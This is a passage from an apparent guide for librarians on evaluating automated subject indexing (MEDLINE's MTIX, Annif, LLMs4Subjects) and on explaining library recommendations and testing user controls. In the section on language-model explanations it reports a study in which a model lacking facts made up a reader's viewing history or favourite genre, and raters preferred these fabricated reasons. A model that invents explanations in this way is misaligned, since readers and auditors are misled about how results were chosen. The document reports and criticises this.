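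Cataloguers can estimate the error rate by checking a sample of records, but this corrects few of the errors. Suppose software has indexed 20,000 records, and cataloguers check 200 at random and find that 30 lack an important heading. The estimated error rate is 15 percent, or about 3,000 records, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2,100 to 4,100. Correcting only those 30 would leave nearly all of the errors in place. In *Subject Indexing in Libraries*, Zakharova (2026) argues that staff should treat an error as a reason to readjust the whole process, including the training data and the software. If most of the 30 records concern rural schools, for example, the library can recheck every record on that topic.

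Flagging directs staff to the records where errors matter most, but the flag may depend on the machine's output. A rule that sends staff every record labelled "clinical trial" will miss a trial that the machine failed to label. A second source of labels reduces this risk. In MEDLINE, for example, publishers can also submit the publication type.

### Scoring one record

In an invented example, software suggests eight headings for a report on school library closures. A cataloguer who sees the suggestions keeps five, deletes three and adds two. A second cataloguer indexes the same report without seeing the suggestions.

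| Heading | Machine | First cataloguer, with suggestions | Second cataloguer, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| School libraries | Suggested | Kept | Chosen |
| Library closures | Suggested | Kept | Chosen |
| Rural schools | Suggested | Kept | Chosen |
| Education finance | Suggested | Kept | Chosen |
| Reading | Suggested | Kept | – |
| Librarians | Suggested | Deleted | – |
| Public libraries | Suggested | Deleted | – |
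| School buildings | Suggested | Deleted | – |
| Volunteers | – | Added | Chosen |
| Classroom libraries | – | Added | Chosen |
| School librarians | – | – | Chosen |

For headings, precision is out of the eight that the machine suggested, and recall is out of the cataloguer's final seven. F1 combines them and falls sharply if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Standard of comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 |
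|---|---|---|---|
| First cataloguer | 5/8 = 62.5% | 5/7 = 71.4% | 66.7% |
| Second cataloguer | 4/8 = 50% | 4/7 = 57.1% | 53.3% |

The first row overstates the machine's accuracy if its suggestions influenced the cataloguer. The report mentions reading only in passing, and she might not have chosen *Reading* herself, but deleting it would have required a decision. Because she kept it, the machine's precision is higher. She also deleted *Librarians* as too broad but didn't replace it with *School librarians*. Because that heading isn't in her final list, the machine's recall isn't reduced for missing it.

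### Indexing a subsample from scratch

One record can't show how much the suggestions influenced the first cataloguer, because two people often choose different headings anyway. To measure this, a library can hide the suggestions for, say, 100 randomly selected records out of its next 1,000. The same cataloguers should work on both groups. If the machine's average F1 is 67 percent on the records with visible suggestions and 55 percent on the others, the suggestions probably account for most of the 12-point difference, though some may be due to chance. A team that works with visible suggestions can use the lower figure to describe how well the machine would do alone.

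Two cataloguers should index some of the 100 records separately. If the F1 between their lists is only 60 percent, the machine's 55 percent is close to the agreement between people.

Scoring the machine against headings that a cataloguer assigned from scratch can also understate its quality, because an acceptable heading that the cataloguer didn't choose counts as an error. After scoring, the library can merge the machine's and cataloguers' headings, hide who chose each one, and have another cataloguer review them. The review can also show whether the machine's influence was useful. If the reviewer accepts *Reading*, the suggestion reminded the first cataloguer of a heading that her colleague overlooked. Stapleton, Dinsmore and colleagues compared machine and manual indexing on journal issues and also found value in combining them (*Computer-assisted Indexing Complements Manual Selection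 of Subject Terms for Metadata*).

There is little evidence on how machine suggestions affect professional indexers. Giustini and colleagues report that indexers at the National Library of Medicine used 70 to 80 percent of the top ten suggestions from its Medical Text Indexer (MTI). That could mean the suggestions were good, that indexers accepted them too easily, or both. Less experienced indexers appeared to rely on the tool heavily by 2007, while some experienced ones ignored it or used it only to check for major topics they had missed. This difference is consistent with automation bias, but none of these findings shows which headings the indexers would have chosen unaided.

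### Automated indexing of MEDLINE

The National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (2021) announced a move from human to automated indexing to make headings available sooner and keep up with the volume of articles. The library completed the change in April 2022. In an online briefing, the National Library of Medicine (2024) said that automation had eliminated a backlog that peaked at over 850,000 records and cut the usual wait for headings from between one and three months to one day.

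The first fully automated system, MTIA, matched words in the title and abstract against a dictionary and applied hundreds of handwritten rules. For example, "patients" triggered the heading *Humans*, except in veterinary journals. Staff could trace many errors to a word or rule and fix it. In 2024 the library replaced MTIA with MTIX, a neural network trained on millions of older records. MTIX has no comparable list of readable rules, but it performs much better.

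| Agreement with human indexing | MTIA | MTIX |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 74% | 76% |
| Recall | 49% | 72% |
| F1, all headings | 58% | 74% |
| F1, check tags | 62% | 87% |
| F1, publication types | 67% | 88% |

The precision and recall figures come from the briefing, which described a test on about 32,000 articles. The F1 scores come from the National Library of Medicine's *MTIX* (2024), which reports a test on about 40,000.

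MTIX assigns about 13 headings to an article, so at 76 percent precision about three of them are not among the human indexer's choices. To find out how many of these were real errors, indexers reviewed MTIX's headings for 185 articles using the full text. They rated almost two-thirds of the extra headings as equal to or better than the original indexing, another quarter as at least partly correct, and 12 percent as errors.

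Counting the equal or better headings as correct raised precision on these articles from 72 to 88 percent, and partial credit raised it to 92. Recall rose less, from 67 to 69 and then 70 percent. These results suggest that MTIX assigns mostly relevant headings but omits many others. The indexers were shown the extra headings, so they may have accepted some that they would not have chosen themselves. True precision probably lies between the raw and adjusted figures. The National Library of Medicine said it had no plans to publish the details, so outsiders can't examine the ratings.

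The standard of comparison was not entirely independent of software either. The library left records with MTIA input out of MTIX's training data, but human indexers had been able to see suggestions from the original MTI since 2002. If those suggestions influenced them, MTIX learned from the resulting choices and scored higher in the tests when it repeated them.

#### What independent studies found

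Amar-Zifkin and colleagues took 998 records that MTIA had indexed in February and March 2023 and excluded 287 that gave too little information or fell outside clinical health sciences. For each of the other 711, two librarians separately named the main concepts from the title and abstract before seeing the headings MTIA had assigned.

| Finding | Records | Share of 711 |
|---|---|---|
| Headings covered the main concepts | 377 | 53.0% |
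| An important concept had no heading | 307 | 43.2% |
| A heading was too broad although a more precise one existed | 68 | 9.6% |
| A subheading was attached to the wrong heading | 17 | 2.4% |

The last three rows overlap because some records had more than one problem. An article about flu vaccination after cardiovascular events had no heading for cardiovascular disease. Two other articles wrongly received headings: one that abbreviated "chronic urticaria" to CU received *Copper*, and one about patients without cancer received *Neoplasms*, the heading for cancer.

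The sample included only records labelled "automated", so it left out those that staff had corrected. The 47 percent error rate therefore applies to the uncorrected records, not to MEDLINE as a whole. The librarians weren't trained indexers, and they did not check whether they agreed on what each article's main concepts were. They also had no human-indexed records for comparison, so the study cannot show that people would have missed fewer concepts.

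MTIX's higher recall should have reduced these omissions, but no independent figure is available yet. In *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine’s Medical Text Indexer*, presented at a conference in June, Amar-Zifkin and Landry (2026) described a repeat of the study on MTIX records. This time the reviewers will agree on the main concepts before comparing them with the headings.

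A narrower study, *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, examined 1,705 records that the library's software had indexed with *Malus*, the apple genus. The heading was wrong in 135 of them (about 8 percent), mostly because the author had used "apple" in a figure of speech. Giustini and colleagues attribute these errors to MTIX, although the library had said that MTIX could avoid mistakes over phrases such as "the elephant in the room". They also cite a study in which MTIX distinguished human from animal research significantly better than MTIA did.

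#### Which records people still correct

Staff review about one-third of the records that MTIX indexes, usually within two weeks. They focus on genes, proteins and publication types such as clinical trials and systematic reviews, which people often search for. This is a sensible use of limited time, but if a record falls outside these categories, a missing heading for patient education may never be added.

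Some weak points are predictable. In the briefing, MTIX scored lower on the check tags for newborns, adolescents, young adults and people aged 80 and over, because abstracts often don't state exact ages. It also did worse on subheadings, which human indexers use inconsistently. MTIX needs many examples to learn a new heading, and the library no longer produces many by hand. In 2024 the library therefore planned to assign new headings by word matching and rules.

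New headings can be difficult for other reasons too. *Trends in use of the new MeSH term “overdiagnosis”* found that some studies with that heading were really about overtreatment, misdiagnosis or false-positive results. A librarian who searches for a recent heading should therefore add ordinary words from titles and abstracts and check a sample of the results. She can also report indexing errors through a form. The library says it reads and answers every report, and that many have revealed systematic errors.

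### Annif in Finland and Germany

The National Library of Finland has been developing Annif, a free toolkit for automated indexing, since 2017. Libraries train it on their own records and lists of headings. In *Annif DIY Automated Subject Indexing Using Multiple Algorithms*, Suominen (2019) presented it as an aid to librarians and reported reassuring results on scientific papers and current books. Results were weaker on other material, such as questions sent to librarians and Finnish Wikipedia articles.

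Annif combines two main types of method. Associative methods learn from existing records which words tend to accompany a heading, so they can assign a heading whose name never appears in the text, but not one that was absent from their training data. Lexical methods match words in the text to the names of headings. They can assign rare or new headings but may assign the wrong one when a word has several meanings.

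The German National Library runs Annif on a much larger scale. *Automatic Subject Cataloguing at the German National Library* (Poley, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the library stopped cataloguing the subjects of digital publications by hand in 2010 and began assigning headings by machine in 2014. Its current Annif-based system has run since spring 2022. The library received about 2.6 million digital publications in 2023, too many for cataloguers to index individually.

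The German National Library's software assigns headings from the Integrated Authority File (GND), the list used in German-speaking libraries. According to the library's *Benchmarking Automatic Indexing Methods on German Scientific Literature* (2025), there are over 1.4 million possible headings, and the current system has room for improvement. In December 2023, the library had about 1.46 million German titles with human-assigned GND headings for training and testing. Popular headings appear on many of those titles, so a large share of the list must have few examples or none.

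The library measures precision, recall and F1, and regularly asks its cataloguing experts for feedback. It puts newly trained models into use several times a year. Poley and colleagues warn that a test can be biased if it includes a reprint or digital edition of a book from the training data. The software may then score well on a work it was effectively trained on. A library testing Annif on its own catalogue should keep all editions of a work together in either the training or the test data.

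### What librarians accepted in LLMs4Subjects

TIB, Germany's national library for science and technology, organised the LLMs4Subjects task to test language models on subject indexing. Teams used the titles and abstracts of German and English records to suggest GND headings. In *SemEval-2025 Task 5*, D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues (2025) scored the suggestions against the headings already in the catalogue. TIB's subject librarians then rated each system's top 20 headings for 122 records as correct, technically correct but irrelevant, or wrong.

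The Finnish team's Annif system ranked first on the full collection when judged against the catalogue, but fourth in the librarians' ratings. DNB-AI, a language-model system from the German National Library, ranked fourth against the catalogue and first in the librarians' ratings. The table gives results for each system's top five suggestions.

| Standard | Annif precision | Annif recall | DNB-AI precision | DNB-AI recall |
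|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing catalogue headings | 26% | 49% | 25% | 47% |
| Librarians, "correct" only | 46% | 30% | 53% | 34% |
| Librarians, including "technically correct but irrelevant" | 66% | 28% | 74% | 33% |

Precision measured against the catalogue is low partly because records have few headings. If a record has three, five suggestions can't exceed 60 percent precision. The librarians also accepted suitable headings that the catalogue lacked, which raised precision but lowered recall, because five suggestions then covered a smaller share of the correct headings. Some of the difference may also come from which records were rated, since the librarians rated only 122.

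A library choosing software should both compare the suggested headings with those in the catalogue and have librarians judge them. The catalogue comparison can cover many records, but it counts suitable alternatives as errors and may favour systems trained to imitate past decisions. Librarians can recognise suitable alternatives, but they saw the suggestions before judging them, and a heading could count as missing only if the catalogue or one of the systems had included it.

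The stricter ratings are more useful for estimating how much work a cataloguer would have. Even with DNB-AI, she would delete two or three of the first five suggestions on average. Using the third row would make the system look much better, because it counts headings she wouldn't want in the record.

Performance also varied by subject. Most systems performed poorly in engineering and traffic engineering, and Annif had low recall in history and economics. A library should therefore calculate scores for each subject before deciding which records can go without review.

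The contest doesn't settle whether language models should replace older methods. *Annif at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025), the Finnish team's own account, describes a system that mainly uses traditional machine learning, with language models translating records and generating extra training examples. For a later contest, Suominen, Inkinen and Lehtinen added language models that rank the candidate headings (*Annif at the GermEval-2025 LLMs4Subjects Task*, 2025).

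### The Library of Congress experiments

The Library of Congress began with a simpler task than subject indexing. UWM's *Humans in the Loop (HITL)* (2025), a page in a University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee resource guide, describes a project the library ran with the company AVP from September 2020 to June 2021. Volunteers and machine learning extracted information such as business names and addresses from digitised US Yellow Pages directories. Assigning a subject heading takes more judgement than comparing an address with a scanned page, because a cataloguer has to decide what a whole book is about and which of several similar headings fits.

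UWM's *Humans-in-the-Loop Recommendations Report* recommends tracking the origin and accuracy of machine-generated data and explaining both to users. A library could record whether a person or a program chose each subject heading, along with the software version and date. MEDLINE already labels whole records as "automated" or "curated", and Amar-Zifkin and colleagues used these labels to select their sample.

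The Library of Congress turned to e-books in a later series of experiments, *Exploring Computational Description*. *Exploring Computational Descriptions for Metadata Creation for E-Books* (Schumann, Kühler and Mergel, 2026) gives the initial budget as $250,000. The first phase, in 2023, tested five machine learning models against records made by cataloguers. The library's *ECD1 Executive Summary* concludes that the models extracted titles, authors and identifiers usefully but had difficulty generating subject headings, genres and dates reliably.

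The second phase examined how to divide work between people and software. The Library of Congress' *ECD2 Final Presentation* sets out a requirement to test at least three workflows in which people review machine output, and raises the question of which combinations produce high-quality records. The library published reports from the experiments in 2024. Its accompanying interview, *Could Artificial Intelligence Help Catalog Thousands of Digital Library Books?* (2024), stresses that benefits, risks, costs and quality must be considered before adoption.

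A language model can suggest a plausible heading that isn't on the official list. *Better Recommendations* (2025) proposes looking up each suggestion in the Library of Congress's online authority service, which doesn't require a cataloguer. The organisers of LLMs4Subjects had a related problem with GPT-4o, which sometimes returned badly formed GND codes. A lookup catches such errors, but it doesn't catch a real heading, such as *Copper*, assigned to the wrong record.

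### Confidence scores and highlighted passages

A confidence score helps a cataloguer decide which suggestions to examine first, but its meaning depends on how the software calculates it. In DNB-AI, several language models propose keywords, and another model matches each keyword to the most similar GND headings. The system adds up the similarity scores, so a heading ranks higher when several models propose something close to it. A further language model rates each heading's relevance from 0 to 10. The system combines this rating with the similarity total to produce the final score, so a score of 0.85 would not mean that the heading has an 85 percent chance of being correct.

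A library can estimate the chance that a machine-assigned heading is right by comparing the software's past scores with cataloguers' judgements. If cataloguers who couldn't see the scores accepted 124 of 200 headings scored between 0.8 and 0.9, headings in that range were right about 62 percent of the time. The library should repeat the calculation for each subject and software version.

A cataloguer cannot use scores to spot a heading that was never among the software's candidates. Showing candidates below the usual cut-off may help a little. In LLMs4Subjects, extending Annif's list from five suggestions to ten raised recall, measured against the catalogue's headings, from 49 to 57 percent. But precision fell from 26 to 16 percent, so only about 6 percent of the additional suggestions matched a catalogue heading.

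A highlighted passage lets the cataloguer check a heading against the text. If the software highlighted "CU" as the reason for *Copper*, she would see the mistake at once. But as with search results, a neural network may highlight a plausible passage that didn't cause its choice, and MTIX can assign a concept that the abstract never mentions. Even when the highlight shows the real reason for a heading, the cataloguer still has to judge whether the topic is important enough to index. The software also highlights nothing for a heading it omitted.

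No published trial appears to have measured whether scores or highlights help cataloguers correct more errors. The closest evidence Giustini and colleagues report is about opinions and use. In 2004, for example, 37 percent of the library's indexers called MTI's suggestions fully helpful and 53 percent called them partially helpful, but these figures don't measure whether the finished records improved.

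A library could test this by randomly assigning cataloguers to see the same suggestions with scores, highlights, both or neither. Other cataloguers would first index the same records from scratch and agree on the correct headings. The library would then count the wrong headings removed, the correct headings deleted and the missing headings added, and record the time taken. Counting only deletions would overlook the most common fault that Amar-Zifkin and colleagues found in MEDLINE, which was an important concept with no heading.

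## Explaining recommendations and letting users correct them

A wrong subject heading can also affect recommendations, because some recommenders compare records by their headings. PubMed, for instance, finds similar articles by comparing MeSH headings as well as the words in titles and abstracts. If an article on chronic urticaria is wrongly given the heading *Copper*, its list of similar articles could include some about the metal. A reader can check a search result against her query, but for a recommendation she often has only the reason shown on the screen.

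Recommenders may work from other people's behaviour, from descriptions of the items, or from a language model's reading of either.

| Method | How it chooses | An honest explanation | A claim the method can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-use | Finds items that the same people borrowed, opened or rated | "40 people borrowed both books" | "Readers with your interests chose this" |
| Content | Compares words, headings or numerical representations | "Both records have the heading *Rural schools*" | "You will find this useful" |
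| Language model | Picks from a list of candidates after processing the reader's history | "A language model chose this using your last 20 loans" | Any more specific reason that nobody has tested |

Content-based recommendations are easiest to explain when the system compares words. Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, worked with LIBRA, which recommended books by comparing their descriptions. Such a system can suggest a book that nobody has rated yet and name the words that matched. If it compares lists of 384 numbers instead, it has no matching words to name, which is the same problem dense retrieval has.

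A language model may choose the items to recommend, or it may only write reasons for choices that other software has already made. In *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, Balog and Radlinski (2020) call the second kind of text a justification, which need only be plausible, and reserve "explanation" for a faithful account of how the choice was made. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) describes a system that comes closer to explanation by using written guidelines to choose items and then showing those guidelines to the user. An auditor could check whether the guidelines affect the choice by editing one and rerunning the system.

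### When a true sentence gives the wrong reason

In an invented library, 100 people have borrowed book A. Of these, 40 have also borrowed book B and 60 have also borrowed book C, a popular textbook. The software measures how close two books are by cosine similarity:

similarity = shared borrowers / √(borrowers of one book × borrowers of the other)

| Book | All borrowers | Shared with A | Share of its borrowers who also borrowed A | Similarity to A |
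|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80 | 40 | 50% | 0.447 |
| C | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 0.190 |

The software ranks B above C. But if the catalogue displays "60 readers of this book also borrowed C" and "40 readers of this book also borrowed B", a reader will conclude that C is the closer match. Both statements are true, but the software did not rank the books by these counts. C ranks below B because so many other people have borrowed C. Even if all 100 of A's borrowers were among C's 1,000, the similarity would be only 0.316.

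Suppose the library has 2,000 active borrowers. Half of them have borrowed C, so about 50 of any 100 would have borrowed it anyway, and A's readers borrowed it only slightly more often. Only four of any 100 would have borrowed B, but 40 of A's readers did.

"Half of B's borrowers also borrowed A" is closer to the real reason, but percentages can mislead too. If a book has only two borrowers and both borrowed A, the percentage is 100, but the book's similarity to A is only 0.141. Counts also show how much evidence there is. Two books with four and five borrowers, two of them shared, have a similarity of 0.447, the same as A and B. The safest explanation gives all three numbers: "40 people borrowed both books, out of 100 who borrowed A and 80 who borrowed B."

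A librarian can test a displayed reason by sorting the recommendations by the number shown beside each one. If the result differs from the order on the screen, the number can't be the whole reason for that order. She also has reason to be wary of any sentence about readers' motives. If 40 people borrowed both A and B because a lecturer assigned them for the same course, they may have no particular interest in common.

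Some co-use systems replace counts with a model that describes each user as a mixture of typical users. Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, built one for films with five user types. The predicted rating is a weighted average of the ratings each type would give. If a person is 70 percent one type, which would rate a film 4.5, and 30 percent another, which would rate it 3, the prediction is 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.05. Anyone with the weights and the types' ratings can check this calculation. The names of the types, such as "The Thought Provoker", are less certain because they came from a language model that the researchers asked to interpret the numbers afterwards.

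### Seven goals and how to measure them

An honest explanation may still fail to do what the library wants. Balog and Radlinski use a list of seven goals for explanations from earlier work by Tintarev and Masthoff. The last column suggests how to measure each goal without relying on opinions.

| Goal | What the explanation should do | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | Whether the reader can predict the effect of a change to her history |
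| Scrutability | Let the reader tell the system that it is wrong | Whether her correction changes the list |
| Trust | Increase her confidence | Whether she relies on good suggestions more than on bad ones |
| Effectiveness | Help her choose well | The difference between her ratings before and after reading the book |
| Persuasiveness | Convince her to borrow | Clicks or loans |
| Efficiency | Help her decide faster | Time taken |
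| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | Whether she keeps using it |

The first well-known experiment measured how persuasive explanations were. In *Explaining collaborative filtering recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) showed 21 different explanations to users of MovieLens, a film recommender, and asked how likely they would be to see the film. A simple chart of similar users' ratings of the film did best, and a statement of the system's past accuracy also did well. The experiment did not test whether persuasive explanations led people to films they disliked.

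Bilgic and Mooney looked for that problem with books. People rated a book after seeing only the explanation, then rated it again after learning more about the book. The chart of similar users' ratings, which had been the most persuasive format for films, led them to overrate books. Their estimates were more accurate when the explanation listed either matching keywords or the reader's earlier ratings that had most influenced the recommendation.

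Balog and Radlinski found little conflict between the goals of explanations, despite their paper's subtitle, *The Conflicting Goals of Explanations*. They had people recommend films to strangers and write a reason with one of seven goals in mind, such as transparency or persuasiveness. The recipients then rated each reason on all seven goals, from 1 to 4. All the ratings rose and fell together to some extent, especially those for trust and persuasiveness. Transparency and scrutability were the most distinct. Reasons written to help a friend decide well scored 3.27 for persuasiveness, while those written to persuade scored 2.86. A neutral plot summary scored 3.12 for persuasiveness and lowest of all for transparency, at 2.76.

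Each of these averages comes from about 30 observations, and the differences nearly vanished when people judged three films at once. The larger limitation is that Balog and Radlinski asked people only how the explanations seemed at the time. Someone persuaded by an explanation to see a bad film will probably also say that it helped her decide. Bilgic and Mooney could detect the conflict because they had a later rating to compare with the first.

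### What people prefer from a language model

Recent experiments with language models have also mostly asked participants for their opinions, and people have often preferred less faithful explanations. Manderlier and colleagues divided 326 students and staff at a French-speaking university into four groups. One group saw film recommendations with no explanation. The other three also saw a language model's explanation, based on the recommender's calculations, films the person had liked, or both.

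People rated the explanations based on films they liked as slightly more transparent than those based on the recommender's calculations, although the recommender did not compare films with the person's favourites. The explanations based on the calculations may have been at a disadvantage because the language model was instructed not to mention user types or the mathematics. It wrote sentences about "epic action" and "stunning visuals" that read like advertisements, so people had little chance to learn how the system worked. The explanations made no significant difference to people's opinions of the recommended films, though people who saw one tended to agree that it made them more likely to watch the film.

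Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, found a stronger preference for unfaithful explanations. Their recommender follows links in a film database, for example from *Interstellar*, which a user had watched, to the genre "drama film" and then to *Dark Water*. A language model, given different facts each time, turned this information into explanations, and 216 people rated a sample.

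| What the language model had to work with | Average rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| No facts about the user's tastes or the system; told to write for a lay user and aim for transparency | 3.63 |
| Viewing history, with the same two instructions | 3.57 |
| Viewing history; told to write for a lay user | 3.49 |
| Viewing history only | 3.49 |
| The actual link between user and film | 3.12 |

When the language model had no facts about the user, it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. People liked these explanations best. They also gave their highest average rating, 3.78, to the statement that the explanation would help them notice wrong recommendations, although four of the five versions contained no information about how the system had chosen the film.

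The experiment can't show that people dislike honesty as such. The faithful explanations averaged one sentence, and people generally rated longer texts higher. The real reason for a recommendation was also sometimes weak, such as that both films were dramas, so a low rating may have been a fair judgment of the recommendation. The viewing histories also weren't the raters' own. A library reader would probably notice if an explanation mentioned a book she had never borrowed, but she would still have trouble noticing a false account of how the software works.

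Wardatzky and colleagues also had 14 language models rate the explanations. The models rated the faithful version lowest too, so a supplier that uses a language model to choose the best wording could discard the accurate one. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend a separate check for factual accuracy, since neither people nor models reliably detected invented content.

Disclosure can also reduce trust for good reason. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which 341 people used a service that recommended fitness plans. Participants trusted the recommendations less when they learned that the service had used their friends' activity on social media. The explanation worked because it gave people a fact they objected to, but a library that judged explanations by their effect on trust would have counted it as a failure.

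A few faults are easier to recognise from the explanation itself. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) describes explanations that cite a true feature of the item that the user doesn't care about. For example, a system might recommend a novel for its battle scenes to someone who avoids them. Other systems learn to write explanations by imitating customer reviews, which are not explanations. *FIRE* (2025) quotes one such system's supposed reason for a recommendation, which begins "i 'm not sure if i 'll be back".

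### What users believe about recommenders

People interpret an explanation based on what they already believe about the system. In *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories*, Ridley surveyed and interviewed 19 Spotify users in Canada and the United States about how the service recommends music. He recruited from the general public because libraries serve people inside and outside universities. He found the participants through Twitter, so they are neither a random sample nor a sample of library readers.

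He identified seven beliefs, or folk theories, some of which the same person could hold at once. Some listeners thought that Spotify follows their instructions, others that it decides for itself, and others that listener and system respond to each other. People also believed that Spotify watches them, exploits their choices, conceals how it works, and senses their feelings. Spotify denies collecting or inferring emotions, but about a third of participants rated their feelings while listening as an important influence on its recommendations.

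The survey suggests that people commonly misunderstand co-use. Participants rated their own actions highest among 22 possible influences, with 95 percent calling what they listened to "very important". They consistently rated other users' behaviour lower. If library readers think the same way, they may assume that a strange suggestion reflects their own history when it comes from what other people borrowed. A sentence with the three borrower counts would correct that belief, whereas "chosen for you" would reinforce it.

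Ridley suggests that librarians teach people to explore which tools can influence a recommender and what effect each one has. One of his participants tried to confuse the algorithm and another thought their actions made little difference, and both could test whether what they did changed their recommendations.

### Controls that a user can test

If a recommendation system lets a reader remove a book from her history, removing it should change the suggestions that depended on it. She can check this without seeing the software, so the control lets her audit the system as well as adjust it. This is a more demanding test than reading the system's explanations, because a language model can write a convincing reason for a list even when the reader's settings have no effect on it.

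Suppose a reader has borrowed A and another book, F. The software adds up each book's similarities to these two, so B scores 0.447 from A and 0.1 from F, a total of 0.547. Book G scores 0.3 from F alone, so B ranks above it. If she removes A from her history, B's score falls to 0.1 and G moves ahead. B may still appear further down because it is still similar to F, so a reader who expected it to vanish would wrongly conclude that the control had failed.

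A librarian can run the test with invented accounts:

1. Give two accounts the same history, and save both lists of recommendations every day for a week to see how much they vary anyway.
2. Write down which suggestions should fall if one book leaves the history.
3. Remove the book from one account and leave the other unchanged.
4. Compare the two lists after the update time that the supplier states, and again a few weeks later.
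5. Put the book back and check whether the suggestions return.

The second account is needed because new books and other people's loans also change the lists. Comparing the lists again later reveals systems that hide an item immediately but keep using it until the supplier retrains the model.

A service may show readers a profile, such as "interested in rural schools, prefers recent work", and invite them to correct it. The recommender may use that text, or a language model may have written it only for display. A librarian can check by adding "beekeeping" to a test profile. If no books about bees appear, although the library has plenty, the text probably has little influence on the recommendations.

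A tester can check whether a setting turns personalisation off by giving two accounts very different histories, switching the setting off in both, and opening the same book's record at the same time. The recommendations should match. If they don't, the cause may be location or an experiment the supplier is running on some of its users, so the tester should ask about these before concluding that the service still uses the histories. The Digital Services Act's requirement for such an option probably doesn't cover an ordinary library catalogue.

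The evidence from a large commercial service is discouraging. *Does This Button Work?* (Mozilla, 2022) tested YouTube's controls with about 22,700 volunteers, who installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting a video. Depending on the volunteer's group, the extension either sent the rejection to YouTube through one of its four controls or did not send it. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube recommended similar videos afterward.

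| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube objected that it does not intend these controls to block whole topics. That is fair for "Not interested", which could refer to one video or to everything like it, but the ambiguity also means that users can't tell what the button does. YouTube may have changed the controls since. A library should write down what each of its own controls is supposed to do before testing it.

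Mozilla's figures do not show how often people in general use such controls, because its volunteers had installed a tool for rejecting videos. A library can measure use in its own service by counting how many of the people who see recommendations open the settings, and how many change something. If hardly anyone changes anything, the default settings matter far more than the choices on offer. Readers who leave the settings alone may be content, but they may also not have found them, or may believe, like some of Ridley's participants, that their actions have little effect.

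### Recommendations and borrowing histories in libraries

Scholarly services have long offered recommendations, and people use them. Lin, DiCuccio and colleagues examined a week of PubMed's logs in *Navigating information spaces* (2008) and found that about a fifth of all but the most trivial sessions included a request for related articles. That is good evidence of demand, but a click doesn't show that the article was useful or that the reader understood why it was recommended.

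The evidence on explanations is thinner for libraries. Bilgic and Mooney studied books, but the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here used films, and Ridley interviewed music listeners. A film mainly has to please the person choosing it, but an article may need to be current, sound and relevant to a student's assignment, so the student has more to lose from a persuasive but empty explanation. Libraries should therefore treat the film results as a reason to be cautious about satisfaction surveys, not as evidence of what their readers want.

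Libraries also face a privacy problem with co-use that a film service might not. To count the people who borrowed both A and B, the software has to connect two loans, perhaps months apart, to the same person. A library that deletes the link between reader and book when the book comes back can't do this. If it keeps the links, it holds a record of what each person has read, and that record could leak or the police could demand it.

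One compromise is to count the records that someone opens during a single visit to the catalogue. BibTip, a recommender that began at the University of Karlsruhe, does this without needing users' names. The evidence is weaker than loan records, because opening a record takes less commitment than borrowing a book, and one visit provides less information than a year of loans.

Anonymous counts also limit what a reader can correct. Once the library has included her loans in the 40 that A and B share and deleted her name, it can't find them to remove them. If it keeps her name and she asks it to withdraw both loans, the similarity changes from 0.447 to 39/√(99 × 79), or 0.441. Nobody could tell from the list of recommendations whether the library had made that change. She can test whether the library has removed a book from her own profile, but only someone with access to the records can confirm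 that it has removed her loan from the counts.

Displayed counts can reveal what people read. If three members of one department are the only borrowers of a specialised thesis, and its record recommends a book on alcohol dependence because "one reader borrowed both", their colleagues can narrow that reader down to three people. A library can reduce this risk by displaying only pairs of books with at least ten shared borrowers. This rule would also remove unreliable matches like the one based on two people. Rarely borrowed books would lose their recommendations, but the library can replace them by comparing subject headings and words, without using anyone's loans.

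Whatever rule it chooses, the library should state it beside the list. Ridley recommends "seamful" design, which shows users a system's gaps and assumptions instead of hiding them to make the experience smoother. A suitable note might read: "Based on print loans since 2023. We leave out e-books and any pair of books with fewer than ten shared borrowers." Readers would then know that the list omits e-books regardless of their quality.

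## Testing whether explanations help people find faults

To find out whether an explanation helps people catch faults, a tester has to show them results with known faults and count how many they catch. Most evaluations instead ask people what they think of the tool. But a note beside a list of recommendations, a highlighted word, a citation or a summary can be accurate and popular without helping anyone notice a bad result.

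### What an approval rate leaves out

The library at San José State University in California spent a year evaluating Primo Research Assistant before switching it on. Holmes and Rodriguez (2025) report in *PRA…we went with it!* that 78 percent of the library faculty, staff and students who tested it approved. The testers thought the assistant could simplify initial research consultations and help students develop research questions.

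That is good evidence that people at the university wanted the tool, but people can approve of an assistant without checking its answers. SJSU Library's *What is OneSearch's AI Research Assistant?* tells students that the references in each summary show how the sources contributed to it, and advises them to fact-check the answers. To learn whether the references help students do this, the library would have to test whether they notice when a summary contains a sentence that its cited source doesn't support.

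Goldman and colleagues at the University of California San Diego judged the quality of the same assistant's results themselves, using a year of queries from undergraduate writing students. This tested the tool, but not whether a student would notice a poor result. ELUNA's *What Students Think About the Primo Research Assistant* (2026), a conference session for Ex Libris customers, drew on student focus groups, which recorded the benefits and concerns students perceived without measuring whether they caught errors.

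Researchers also often measure opinions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 user studies of explanations in search, recommendation and similar systems. It cites an earlier review in which questionnaires mainly asked about transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. Other studies measure performance, such as how long people take and how often they are right.

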